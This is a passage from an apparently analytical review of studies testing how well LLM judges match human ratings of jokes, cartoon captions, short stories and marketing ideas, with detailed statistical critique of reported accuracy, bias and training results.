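DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 have similar overall scores for different reasons. DeepSeek's verdict changed with the order of the texts on most pairs, but it matched the annotators' fairly often on the rest, which were presumably the easier ones. Kimi's verdict stayed the same on almost nine pairs in ten but often differed from the annotators'. Correcting for position bias could help a user of DeepSeek decide which verdicts to trust, but it would help little with Kimi.

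### Japanese joke answers

In the Japanese game oogiri, players try to give a funny answer to a topic. Asked what a taxi driver who has "awakened" would say, a player might answer, "I can make this traffic jam 'disappear.' Should I?" *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used topics and answers from two websites where users vote on the answers. For each of 200 topics, the study included the answers with the most votes, an average number and the fewest, along with AI-written answers and a joke that had won the vote on an unrelated topic.

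Four native Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 on funniness and five other qualities, and three LLM judges did the same.

| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Winner from another topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
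| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Deliberately serious, by GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The recruits' ratings clearly agreed with the websites' votes. Their average scores for the three levels of votes were about 0.65 points apart. If the scores were roughly normal and independent, the average of four raters would rank the answer with more votes higher in about 80% of comparisons. A small panel can therefore approximate public votes quite well, at least when the jokes differ this much in popularity.

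The judges put the levels in the right order 50.9% (GPT-4.1), 51.9% (Gemini) and 54.1% (Claude) of the time. Sakabe and colleagues do not state the chance level, but the figures almost certainly count pairs of answers, for which guessing gives 50%. If they counted full orderings of three answers, chance would be one in six, and the judges would have sorted half of the topics perfectly. That can't be right, because their average scores for the three levels are almost the same. With about 600 pairs, the standard error is around 2 points, so only Claude's result gives even weak evidence of skill.

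The model judges also gave high marks to jokes that had nothing to do with the topic. People gave these an average of 0.68, the lowest of any type, while Gemini gave them 3.29, slightly more than it gave the least popular real answers. GPT-4.1 scored them about 1.1 points lower than the most popular answers for relevance, but only 0.2 points lower for funniness. These jokes had all won elsewhere, so the judges may have been responding to features that make a line sound like a joke. The T5 model that picked the New Yorker's finalists without any information about the cartoon must have relied on similar cues.

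A useful test for any caption judge is to attach top captions to the wrong cartoons and check that their scores drop sharply. If the scores stay high, the judge is not assessing whether the caption fits the drawing, even if it ranks ordinary pairs fairly accurately.

Within each level of votes, the correlation between people's and judges' funniness scores was close to zero. This is partly expected, because answers with similar numbers of votes differ less in quality and an average of four ratings is noisy. But the correlations were between 0.43 and 0.48 on the deliberately serious answers, so the same small panel could still reveal agreement. The judges were much better at recognizing answers that were hardly jokes than at telling good jokes from mediocre ones.

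People's funniness ratings were most closely related to how relatable an answer was, whereas the judges' were most closely related to its novelty. This resembles the difference in weights that Cao and colleagues found among judges of chatbot answers. The difference in weights does not fully explain the result, because the judges also disagreed with people about which answers were relatable, with correlations of only 0.25 to 0.30.

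### Sixty pairs of AI jokes

*HumorGen* had Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that judged Tutone and colleagues' stories, compare pairs of AI-written jokes and choose one from each. Three volunteers, all native English speakers, also judged 60 pairs without knowing which models had written the jokes. Llama agreed with the volunteers' consensus on 58.3% of the pairs and with their individual votes 52.4% of the time.

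*HumorGen* reports a rate of 58.3%, or 35 pairs out of 60. Random guessing would score at least that high about 12% of the time, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 71%. The paper nevertheless describes the result as well above chance.

Agreement among the volunteers was 31.7%, presumably the share of pairs on which all three made the same choice. Three people choosing at random between two jokes would all agree 25% of the time, so this is also close to chance. It implies that any two volunteers would agree on at most about 54% of pairs, for an alpha near 0.1 if the two choices were equally common. *HumorGen* reports a higher alpha of 0.41 for the volunteers and the judge together, which is hard to reconcile with these percentages.

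Because the volunteers agreed so little, the test doesn't show whether the judge can match readers' preferences. If the volunteers had hardly any shared preference between these jokes, the judge had little to match, so its 58.3% isn't evidence of a poor judge. *HumorGen* describes these pairs as choices between two good jokes, neither objectively worse. A test on such close pairs needs many more readers per pair to show which joke people prefer, if either.

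### Lay readers, trained annotators and experts

These panels had different standards. Sakabe and colleagues recruited people without regard to education, while Ying and colleagues trained their annotators to score predictable texts no higher than 2 out of 3. A reader who enjoys clear, conventional stories might have given such a text the top score. A model that rated stories as this reader does would be marked wrong on WritingPreferenceBench, even though it might predict the general public's preferences correctly.

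Recent evidence suggests that many ordinary readers like AI stories. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published an experiment on this in *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories. People wrote three of the stories and ChatGPT wrote the other three, on similar themes. The researchers told every participant who had written the story, but sometimes gave a false label so they could separate the effect of the text from that of the label.

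Readers rated the AI stories as more absorbing and of higher quality. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that they liked these stories most when they wrongly believed a person had written them. Weisberg suggests that readers preferred the AI stories because AI prose tends to be clearer, more direct and easier to process.

With about 280 readers per story, the ratings of these six stories should be fairly precise. The comparison between human and AI writing is much less precise because it depends on three stories of each kind. One unusually dull human story could account for much of the difference. Readers in an earlier study, described in University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), had a different response, finding ChatGPT's stories nearly as good as human ones but less engaging. Better models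 or a different choice of stories might explain the change.

Experts can differ from lay readers both in what they value and in how finely they distinguish between qualities. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, studied two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, as judges of 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The crowd workers gave a summary much the same score on all four, as if they were rating it overall, while the experts treated the four as separate qualities. Both models were closer to the experts in this respect, though neither grouped the qualities quite as the experts did.

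This finding does not establish general agreement with expert taste. On three of the four qualities, the judges' scores had an alpha of 0.48 to 0.64 with the experts' median. On fluency, the alpha was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, which is worse than chance. The crowd workers also disagreed with the experts on fluency, with an alpha of −0.39. The judges may have disagreed partly because they were instructed to look for formatting problems and all of the summaries were in lower case.

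The models' internal activity contained information about fluency that their reported scores did not reflect. Haldar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from selected patterns of activity inside each model. On fluency, it reached an alpha of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen, although it had the advantage of learning from the experts' ratings.

News summaries, unlike jokes, can be checked against an article. But the poetry study by Sawicki and colleagues suggests a similar pattern in creative writing, since its LLM judges agreed with magazine editors rather than with non-expert readers. On some texts, an LLM judge may therefore be a better substitute for an editor than for the public, and a researcher who validates it only against experts would miss this difference.

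### When a liking for AI prose is an error

A judge is wrong to favor AI texts if the intended audience, not knowing who wrote them, disagrees. GPT-4.1 and Claude were plainly wrong about the oogiri answers. Both rated the answers from all three AI models above the most popular human answers, but people rated them below human answers with an average number of votes. A developer who relied on either judge would wrongly conclude that AI had overtaken the best human players.

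The same three judges ranked the AI models in the same order as people did, with Gemini's answers funniest, then GPT-4.1's, then Claude's. So a judge can have a strong bias toward AI text and still be useful for comparing AI models, because the bias helps all of them. However, three models have only six possible orders, so a judge guessing at random would match people's order one time in six. The judges are also too similar for their agreement to count as three separate confirmations.

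For the short stories, the judge's preference may be closer to lay taste. Tutone and colleagues' readers leaned slightly toward the AI stories, and Sears and Weisberg's readers also liked the AI stories better. If the judge is meant to predict readers like these, it is wrong only about how strong the preference is, but the same preference could be a serious mistake in predicting the choices of a literary editor who looks for originality.

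A judge should not simply favor AI stories, even when readers prefer them on average. Suppose readers prefer the AI story in 60 of 100 pairs that each match one AI story with one human story. A judge that always chooses the AI story will be right 60% of the time, but it can't choose between two stories by people. A judge that reads both stories and is right in 60% of cases, whichever story readers preferred, will have the same overall accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for the pairs that AI won and the pairs that people won would distinguish the two judges, because the first would score 100% and 0%, and the second would score 60% on both.

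## Training experiments: teaching a judge the taste of a crowd

Most of the judges described so far were general-purpose models working from a prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried to find out what such a judge lacks when it ranks captions. It might misread the drawing, miss the joke, or get the joke but lack information about what this audience enjoys. They worked on the three problems in turn, and training GPT-4o on the contest's votes produced the biggest improvement.

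The study used 379 contests, 279 for training and 100 for testing. Each contest supplied ten easy pairs, which matched the top ten entries with those ranked 1,000 to 1,009, and ten hard pairs, which matched entries ranked 30 to 39 with those ranked 300 to 309. The full easy and hard test sets therefore have 1,000 pairs each, and accuracy on either has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points. The figures here come from the version published in November 2025, which differs in places from the February preprint.

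| Who or what chose | Easy pairs (%) | Hard pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original descriptions | 70 | – |
| GPT-4o, corrected descriptions | 73 | – |
| The same, with GPT-4o's explanations | 71 | – |
| The same, with o1-preview's explanations | 76 | – |
| The same, with a persona, full test set | 71.3 | 56.2 |
| Trained GPT-4o, no explanations | 79.4 | 59.7 |
| Trained GPT-4o, o1-preview's explanations | 84.7 | 63.0 |
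| Five experts, average | 78.0 | 61.6 |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0 | 66.0 |
| Best expert | 85.3 | 68.0 |

### Seeing the drawing and getting the joke

The judge worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, and 89 of the 379 descriptions (23.5%) contained errors. For example, GPT-4o described a drawing of two snakes, one swallowing a calf-like animal, as a turtle and a snake facing each other. After reviewers pointed out the errors and GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions, the judge's accuracy rose from 70% to 73%. If faulty descriptions were equally common among the test cartoons, accuracy on the affected cartoons rose by about 13 points. Part of the 3-point overall gain could be due to chance.

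Next, the researchers had a model explain why each caption in a pair was funny and gave the judge both explanations. The prompt called every caption "the winning caption", even one ranked 1,000th, so the explanations did not give away the answer. This wording also pushed the model to find merit in weak jokes. GPT-4o's own explanations lowered accuracy slightly, to 71%, while those from o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, raised it to 76%. A humor expert found that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke.

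So the model usually understood the joke, but the judge still picked the less popular caption about a quarter of the time. A separate benchmark shows the same gap between understanding jokes and predicting which ones people prefer. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced HumorBench, which tests whether models' explanations of about 300 cartoon captions cover a total of 499 specific points. In one cartoon, a politician tells woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." A full explanation must mention that "weasel" is an insult for politicians and that the word has two meanings here. OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of the points. On Zhou and colleagues' caption pairs, it picked the more popular caption 67.0% of the time in the easy set and 55.9% in the hard one.

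These percentages aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would score 50% on pairs and close to zero on explanations. HumorBench also contains only contest finalists and professionally published cartoons, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognize a weak joke.

Grading errors probably don't explain the gap, though. GPT-4o, which graded the explanations, agreed with human experts 92% of the time. It passed 14.8% of the answers that the experts failed and failed 6.5% of those they passed. Narad and colleagues therefore treat the scores as upper bounds, but when most answers are right, more are wrongly failed than wrongly passed. If the same error rates hold for o3, its true score would be about 92%.

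### Telling the model who the readers are

If the judge lacks information about the audience's taste, the easiest remedy is to describe the audience in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues wrote eleven personas, including a New Yorker reader, a computer science student who enters every contest, and Bob Mankoff. They tested the personas on 200 easy pairs, with o1-preview's explanations in the prompt.

GPT-4o scored highest, at 76.5%, with the persona of a white female lawyer in her fifties, compared with 73.5% with no persona. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because it was the best of eleven attempts and the difference between two personas' scores has a standard error of about 2.4 points if they give different answers on 12% of the pairs, as the researchers' agreement figures suggest. Results for other models were inconsistent. The male version of the lawyer raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score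 by 6 points and lowered o3-mini's by 11. GPT-4o in the role of Mankoff scored 73.5%, the same as with no persona, while Mankoff himself scored 85.3% in the expert test.

A one-line persona gives a model little information about the person it is supposed to represent. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, July 2026) uses much longer personas. Its survey tool has a pool of 34,907 life stories, each several paragraphs long, which language models wrote in answer to questions from a real interview project. The model reads one story and then answers as that person.

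In each of 49 caption contests, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked at the cartoon and chose between two captions as 20 simulated readers with life stories and 20 with short demographic descriptions. The majority picked the human favorite in 59.2% of contests with life stories and 51.0% with short descriptions. With so few contests, the 95% intervals run from 45% to 72% and from 38% to 64%, so neither result is clearly better than guessing.

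The share of simulated votes is more informative because it uses all 20 answers. Life stories moved the model toward the crowd's choice, raising the human favorite's share from 52.0% to 59.8%, a difference of 7.8 points (95% interval 3.2 to 12.8). But if 20 independent readers each had a 59.8% chance of choosing the favorite, they would produce the right majority about 80% of the time, not the observed 59%. The simulated readers apparently tended to make mistakes on the same cartoons, so adding more of them would not help much. Yu and colleagues recommend the tool for trying out surveys but say it does not replace human participants.

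### Training on the votes

Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to pick the caption the crowd had ranked higher, using 5,580 pairs, 20 from each training cartoon. The model's input was the cartoon's description, the two captions and o1-preview's explanations. Its accuracy was 84.7% on the easy pairs and 63.0% on the hard ones.

The measured gain from training depends on the baseline, and the paper reports several. The summary compares 84.7% with 67%, the best result from the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, but that difference also includes the effect of better descriptions and explanations. With both, untrained GPT-4o scores 76% in one table, 73.5% in another that uses 200 pairs, and 71.3% in a third that uses a persona and the full test set. Training therefore added about 9 to 13 points, which is too much to put down to chance.

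It is less certain how much the explanations helped. Without them, the trained model scored 79.4% on the easy pairs, so they seem to have added 5.3 points. In the preprint, however, the model with explanations scored 82.4% on the easy pairs and 63.2% on the hard ones, while the scores without explanations were the same as in the published version. By those figures, the explanations added only 3 points on the easy pairs.

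No cartoon appeared in both training and testing, so the model could not succeed by remembering which captions had won. It may still have learned what popular captions tend to sound like, regardless of the drawing. The main evidence against this is that correcting the cartoon descriptions raised the trained model's score from 81.3% to 84.7%, which should not happen if it ignored them. But with the preprint's figure, the gain is only 1.1 points. Training a version on captions alone would show how much the drawing contributes.

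The training pairs also came from exactly the same ranks as the test pairs, so accuracy on other pairs might be lower.

### The five experts

Zhou and colleagues recruited five well-known figures from the caption-contest world, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts. In the preprint, the trained model scored 82.4% and the best human expert 85.3%. The main text correctly put the model slightly below him, but the table caption said that it outperformed him. In the published version's table caption, they wrote only that the model outperforms several of the experts.

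The model's 84.7% is statistically indistinguishable from the 84.0% of the experts' majority vote, which rests on only 50 pairs and has a standard error of 5.2 points. The model led the average expert by 6.7 points. The standard error of the experts' average would be 2.6 points if their 250 answers were independent, but it rises to about 4 because all five experts judged the same 50 pairs. The lead is then 1.6 standard errors, which suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one.

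The tasks differed too. The experts compared the 1st caption with the 1,000th and the 30th with the 300th, while the model's pairs came from anywhere in each tier. The experts saw the drawing and, like the workers in Zhang and colleagues' test, chose the funniest caption without any examples of this crowd's choices. (The best expert's percentages and standard errors also fit 150 answers on each set, not the 50 that the paper describes.)

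Any two experts agreed with each other on 77% of the easy pairs, about as often as a typical expert agreed with the crowd. If five experts were each right 78% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 93% of the time. It was right only 84% of the time, so they often made the same errors. They may have shared a professional taste that differs from the voters', or some pairs may have been hard for everyone. If the experts' taste did differ, the model had an advantage because it had learned from the voters directly.

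### Judges trained on Reddit votes

LitBench includes a training set of 43,827 pairs of stories posted before 2023, filtered in the same way as the later test pairs. Fein and colleagues used these pairs to train two kinds of reward model.

The first kind reads one story at a time and gives it a score. It uses the Bradley–Terry method, except that the model has to work out a story's strength from the text. If $r_{\text{chosen}}$ is the score of the story with more upvotes and $r_{\text{rejected}}$ the score of the other, training tries to make this loss small:

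$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the model gives the more popular story a score of 1.2 and the other one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the implied probability that the more popular story wins is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training pushes the more popular story's score up and the other's down, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.31 with the original scores and 0.69 with the reversed ones.

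This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 doesn't by itself show whether a story is good. The model also gives each story a single number, so it can represent only one ranking. If horror fans and comedy fans rank two stories in opposite orders, the model can't represent both groups' preferences.

The second kind of reward model reads both stories and predicts the letter of the preferred one, much like the trained caption judge. The best models of each kind picked the preferred story in 78% of the test pairs, compared with 73% for the best zero-shot judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gap of about four standard errors. The test stories are all newer than the training stories, so these results are also evidence that the forum's taste stays fairly stable over time. Among models of the second kind, those with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters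 did about as well as much larger ones.

Fein and colleagues also trained judges to write out their reasoning before giving the letter, using rationales from GPT-4.1 as examples. Accuracy fell to 72%, or 74% for the largest of these models.

### Why explanations helped with captions and reasoning hurt with stories

The two experiments used written reasoning in different ways. The caption judge received explanations from another model and was trained only to choose a caption, so it could learn to ignore an unhelpful explanation. The story judge had to learn to write reasoning like GPT-4.1's and then reach a verdict from that reasoning. GPT-4.1 scored only 70.2% on LitBench, so the story judge was imitating a weaker judge than the one trained on verdicts alone. Much of its training also went into reproducing paragraphs of reasoning, because the verdict was only a single letter at the end.

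Explanations can also add more to a caption than to a short story. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples reads "Ok, just figured out why those foursomes in front of us disappeared." The caption makes no sense until the reader connects the golfers with the UFO in the drawing, and o1-preview's explanation made that connection. A short story already contains everything the reader needs, so a rationale mostly repeats or evaluates the text.

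A third possibility is that the appeal of jokes is easier to put into words. Spangher and colleagues compared models that see only scores on written criteria with models trained on the full text. For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, the criteria-only model ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5% of the time, and the full-text model did so 79.2%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the criteria captured 16.5 of the 29.2 points that the full-text model gained over chance, or 57%. For upvotes on the forum r/Jokes, they captured about 85% of the gain. The comparison did not include cartoon captions, which are probably closer to jokes than to stories.

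Vural and colleagues offer a partial test, because they trained caption judges to generate their own reasoning. They aimed to have the models identify what is odd in the drawing, work out how the caption resolves it, and then choose. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example reasoning from a template based on how professional captionists work. A later training stage rewarded correct choices, references to the drawing and good style. The table shows their smallest model's results on the ranking task from *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, where the standard error is about 2.5 points.

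| Training of the smallest model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.1 |
| Example reasoning only | 56.9 |
| Rewards only | 59.0 |
| Reading about cartoon humor, then rewards | 52.0 |
| Reading, example reasoning and rewards | 64.4 |

Imitating reasoning did little by itself, as with the stories. It seems to have helped when combined with rewards for the right choice, but the evidence is weak because each version was run only once. Asking the untrained models to reason step by step did not consistently help.

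Rewarding the verdict can also reinforce bad reasoning, because a judge that guesses between two texts is right half the time. *EnGRICH* tries to fix this by using 12,000 critiques written by people to teach a second model which points a good critique should cover. That model then grades the judge's reasoning during training. A wrong verdict gets no reward, and a right one gets a larger reward if the reasoning covers those points. *EnGRICH* reports improvements over other training methods on all seven of its benchmarks, including LitBench. The judge in *UniCreative* also writes out its reasons, and the paper reports that training on preference data helped keep that reasoning stable.

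Reasoning can also help with one aspect of a story and hurt with another. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) trained three small models to grade fiction with and without example reasoning. For the largest Qwen model, the examples lowered agreement with the reference scores from 0.36 to 0.25 on narrative pacing but raised it from 0.29 to 0.35 on the balance of scene and exposition (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement changed in the same directions for the other two models. LitBench therefore doesn't show that reasoning is bad for judging stories in general. A more direct test would be to give a LitBench judge notes on each story from a stronger model, as Zhou and colleagues did with captions.

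### Other pairs, other readers and AI-written text

Models can learn a taste that voters share, both for captions and for Reddit stories, but what they learn can be quite specific to the data. Vural and colleagues' largest model improved from 55.6% to 76.1% on the ranking task just described. On Zhou and colleagues' easy pairs, which come from the same magazine's contest, it improved only from 53.7% to 62.6%, and on the hard pairs it stayed at about 50%. Ordinary people also found these pairs harder than the ranking task, so poor transfer doesn't fully explain the smaller gains.

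Different groups of readers can have opposite preferences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), people compared excerpts by human writers with excerpts by GPT-4o, which was given instructions and examples but no special training. College-educated readers preferred the style of GPT-4o's excerpt with a probability of 0.53, compared with 0.32 for readers with graduate training in creative writing. A judge that had learned to predict the first group's choices perfectly would be wrong about the second group's choices most of the time.

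Fitting the judge to each reader is one way around this. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (November 2026) describes models that infer a person's taste from a few of their judgments and then predict the rest. The simplest model assumes that everyone has the same taste. The next lets people differ in how much they care about each quality, and a further one lets a person dislike what most people like. For artworks, some people's preferences on the scale from abstract to figurative ran opposite to the majority's, and only a model that allowed such reversals could capture them. The study used faces, photographs and artworks, so it is no evidence about jokes, but people might split over puns in the same way.

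AI-written text is even further from the judge's training data. Fein and colleagues had their trained judge rank 64 stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for each of 40 premises, then showed recruited readers its favorite and least favorite. Readers chose the favorite 57% of the time and the other story 41%, so the judge's preferences carried over to some extent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The 57% counts individual readers' choices, so it isn't directly comparable to the judge's 78% on pooled Reddit votes. Readers also saw only the two extremes of the 64 stories, and the result for two stories of similar quality would probably be closer to 50%. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports a similar weakness in its own trained judge, which fell behind on pairs where language models had written both stories. Its developers suspect the stories were too alike.

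According to *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a judge's accuracy on familiar pairs may not predict how useful it is for training a writing model. Anyone who plans to use the caption judge on AI-written captions would need new votes on some of those captions from the intended readers.

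## Comparisons of models: when the judge and people disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested their GPT-4 judges on captions written by people, but they wanted to use a judge to compare people with machines. For 91 cartoons, they had various language models write ten captions each, and the judge compared each set of ten with the captions that had finished in the contest's top ten. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo with human-written descriptions, which had picked the higher of two tiers of human captions 77.5% of the time. It preferred the captions by Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, to the human top ten in 54.4% of comparisons.

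People chose Claude's captions less often than the judge did. Six workers recruited through the survey platform Prolific chose them 35.4% of the time (the paper's text gives 34%), and the New Yorker's former cartoon editor chose them 1.6% of the time. A developer who saw only the judge's figure might have concluded that Claude's captions matched the ten best of some 6,000 contest entries.

### How firm the three figures are

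The judge's win rates are all multiples of 1/182, so the judge apparently compared each pair of groups twice, presumably once in each order. Two verdicts on the same captions are not independent, so the standard error could be as high as 5.2 percentage points. With that standard error, the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 65%, so even the judge's verdicts don't establish that Claude's captions were better than the human ones.

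The workers' figure is also uncertain, because six people are a small sample and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many comparisons the workers made. If individual workers' rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, sampling only six people would add a standard error of about 6 points. With that included, and assuming at least one verdict per cartoon, the 19-point gap between the judge and the workers is about twice its standard error. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

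The editor's 1.6% is consistent with his choosing Claude's captions once in 61 to 64 comparisons. If so, his true rate is unlikely to be above 9%. He found the human captions "better phrased and more concise even independent from being funny", and he considered AI's wordiness a liability in a caption, so his choices reflected craft as well as humor. He may also have recognized some of the winning captions, or guessed from the style which group a machine had written.

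Wordiness doesn't explain every weak caption. For the cartoon of aliens at a mall, Claude wrote "Let's hit the food court first. I'm craving some Jupiter fries", which is one word shorter than the crowd's favorite, about death rays and sporting goods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI captions are also weak because they rarely support more than one reading. The editors' choice for this cartoon, "Oh sure, now you look at a map", is about lost aliens but also about any driver who refused to ask for directions.

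### What the 77.5% had measured

After the judge passed a test on two groups of human captions, the researchers used it to compare human captions with AI captions. The table shows how often each judge preferred the human top ten in the two kinds of comparison.

| Who chose | Top ten over places 1,000–1,009 (%) | Top ten over Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo judge | 77.5 | 45.6 |
| Workers, shown the cartoon | 57.5 | 64.6 |
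| Former cartoon editor | 94.3 | 98.4 |

Against the top ten human captions, Claude's captions did slightly worse with the workers and the editor than human captions from around 1,000th place, though the difference could be chance. The judge put Claude's captions roughly level with the top ten. It also preferred them to the captions ranked 1,000 to 1,009 in 81.9% of comparisons, about as often as it had preferred the human top ten to that tier. Random mistakes would not produce this pattern, so the judge seems to have favored something in Claude's captions that people did not.

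A test on human captions can easily miss such a preference. Suppose a judge favors captions that spell out the joke, and these are equally common in both human tiers. The preference helps both tiers equally and has little effect on the judge's accuracy. But if a model spells out the joke in nearly every caption, the preference helps it in nearly every comparison. This is only a possible explanation, since nobody has tested why the judge preferred Claude's captions.

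The AI groups were also less varied. Different people wrote the ten human captions, while each model wrote its ten in response to a single prompt. On a measure of variety in meaning, both human tiers scored 0.75, compared with 0.68 for Claude and 0.58 for GPT-4o. The accuracy test therefore did not show how the judge would compare a varied group with a more repetitive one.

Position bias could also explain part of the gap between the judge and the workers. Zhang and colleagues used pairs of human groups to set the threshold that corrects for this bias. If that threshold suited AI captions less well, the judge would have changed its choice more often when the groups swapped places, which moves the win rate toward 50%. This alone would not push Claude's win rate above 50%.

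The 77.5% result is good evidence that the judge can distinguish very popular human captions from moderately popular ones, for this readership, when it sees ten of each. Someone could reasonably use the judge on new contest entries with a similar gap in quality. Using it on AI captions, for different readers, or on groups that are closer in quality requires a new test.

### Correcting for the judge's known errors

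A researcher might hope to fix the 54.4% by allowing for the judge's known error rate. There is a standard formula for this, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let $\pi$ be the share of comparisons in which people prefer the AI captions. The judge picks the AI captions with probability $a$ when people prefer them, and picks the human captions with probability $b$ when people prefer those. The judge's expected win rate for the AI is then

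$$p = \pi a + (1-\pi)(1-b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{p + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

As an illustration, suppose the judge errs equally in both directions at its measured accuracy, so that $a$ and $b$ are both 0.775. The corrected figure is

$$\pi = \frac{0.544 + 0.775 - 1}{0.775 + 0.775 - 1} = 0.58$$

The correction moved the estimate from 54.4% to 58%, further from the workers' 35.4%. The algebra is correct, but the error rate it uses came from a different kind of comparison.

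By the same formula, if people's true rate was 35.4%, a judge with 77.5% accuracy in both directions ($a = 0.775$) should have preferred Claude's captions about 42% of the time. To reach 54.4% with the same accuracy where people preferred Claude's captions, the judge would have to pick Claude's captions in 42% of the comparisons where people preferred the human ones, instead of the expected 22.5%.

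The workers' error rate on human captions does not apply to the comparison with Claude's captions either. In the test on human captions, they chose the top ten 57.5% of the time, an error rate of 42.5%. If they made errors at that rate in both directions, they would choose Claude's captions at least 42.5% of the time, even if the crowd preferred the human caption for every cartoon. They chose Claude's captions 35.4% of the time, so the formula gives an impossible value of −47%. Perhaps the workers found the difference between human and AI captions easier to notice than the difference between two tiers of human captions.

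### Right about most items but wrong about the models

People usually want to compare models, not individual captions. A judge can be right about most pairs of captions and still rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose models X and Y each write a caption for 100 cartoons, and readers prefer X's caption for 55 of them.

| | Judge picks X | Judge picks Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers prefer X | 40 | 15 | 55 |
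| Readers prefer Y | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The judge is right about 85 of the 100 cartoons, but it gives Y a 60–40 victory because all 15 of its errors favor Y.

A much less accurate judge can rank the models correctly if its errors are balanced. If readers prefer X's caption in 55% of comparisons, and the judge is right 60% of the time whichever caption they prefer, it will pick X in about 51% of comparisons ($0.55 \times 0.6 + 0.45 \times 0.4$). That lead is so small that it would take about 10,000 comparisons to reach two standard errors.

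In general, let $e_X$ be the share of all comparisons that the judge wrongly awards to X, and $e_Y$ the share it wrongly awards to Y. The judge's win rate for X is

$$\pi + e_X - e_Y$$

where $\pi$ is X's true share. The order therefore depends on the difference between the two kinds of error, which an overall accuracy figure does not reveal. A bias toward AI text in general largely cancels out when both models are AIs, as with the Japanese joke answers, but a bias toward one model's style can easily reverse a close result.

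Raw agreement would also mislead here. A program that always chose the human captions would agree with the editor 98.4% of the time without reading any captions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges in *Reliability without Validity* and warned against relying on raw agreement to validate them.

The order of the models in the caption study also depended on the judge. Zhang and colleagues had a second judge, GPT-4o with the cartoon, which compared the best caption from each group. These are the win rates of the four commercial models' setups against the human top ten:

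| Who wrote the captions | GPT-4 Turbo, overall (%) | GPT-4o, best pick (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o, description only | 44.5 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o, with cartoon | 42.3 | 47.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.5 | 23.6 |

Both judges ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo last, but one ranked Claude first and the other ranked it third. GPT-4o may have favored its own captions, but the judges also answered different questions, and gaps of a few points are within sampling error. Claude's 40.1% is fairly close to the workers' 35.4%, even though the workers were choosing the better group overall.

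### Marketing ideas

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) compared how language-model judges and people ranked 16 models. The models wrote short marketing insights, campaign ideas and "wild ideas" for 100 brands. A group of 678 advertising and marketing professionals made 11,012 pairwise comparisons without knowing which models had written the texts. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if a judge's choice changed with the order. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry method to turn each set of verdicts into a ranking.

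Three judges, three prompts and three kinds of task give 27 rank correlations between a judge's ranking of the models and the professionals' ranking. They range from 0.04 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. The judges often ranked OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals ranked it near the middle. Gemini also rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B relatively highly on campaign ideas. Bhat and colleagues conclude that LLM judges should not be used to select or rank models.

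The human rankings were uncertain too. Overall, people would prefer the top model to the bottom one only about 61% of the time. Within one kind of task, the gap in Bradley–Terry strength between the top and bottom models rarely exceeded 0.3. Assuming the comparisons were evenly divided among models and kinds of task, each model's strength within one kind of task has a standard error of about 0.09. Sixteen equally good models would then show a gap of about 0.3 by chance.

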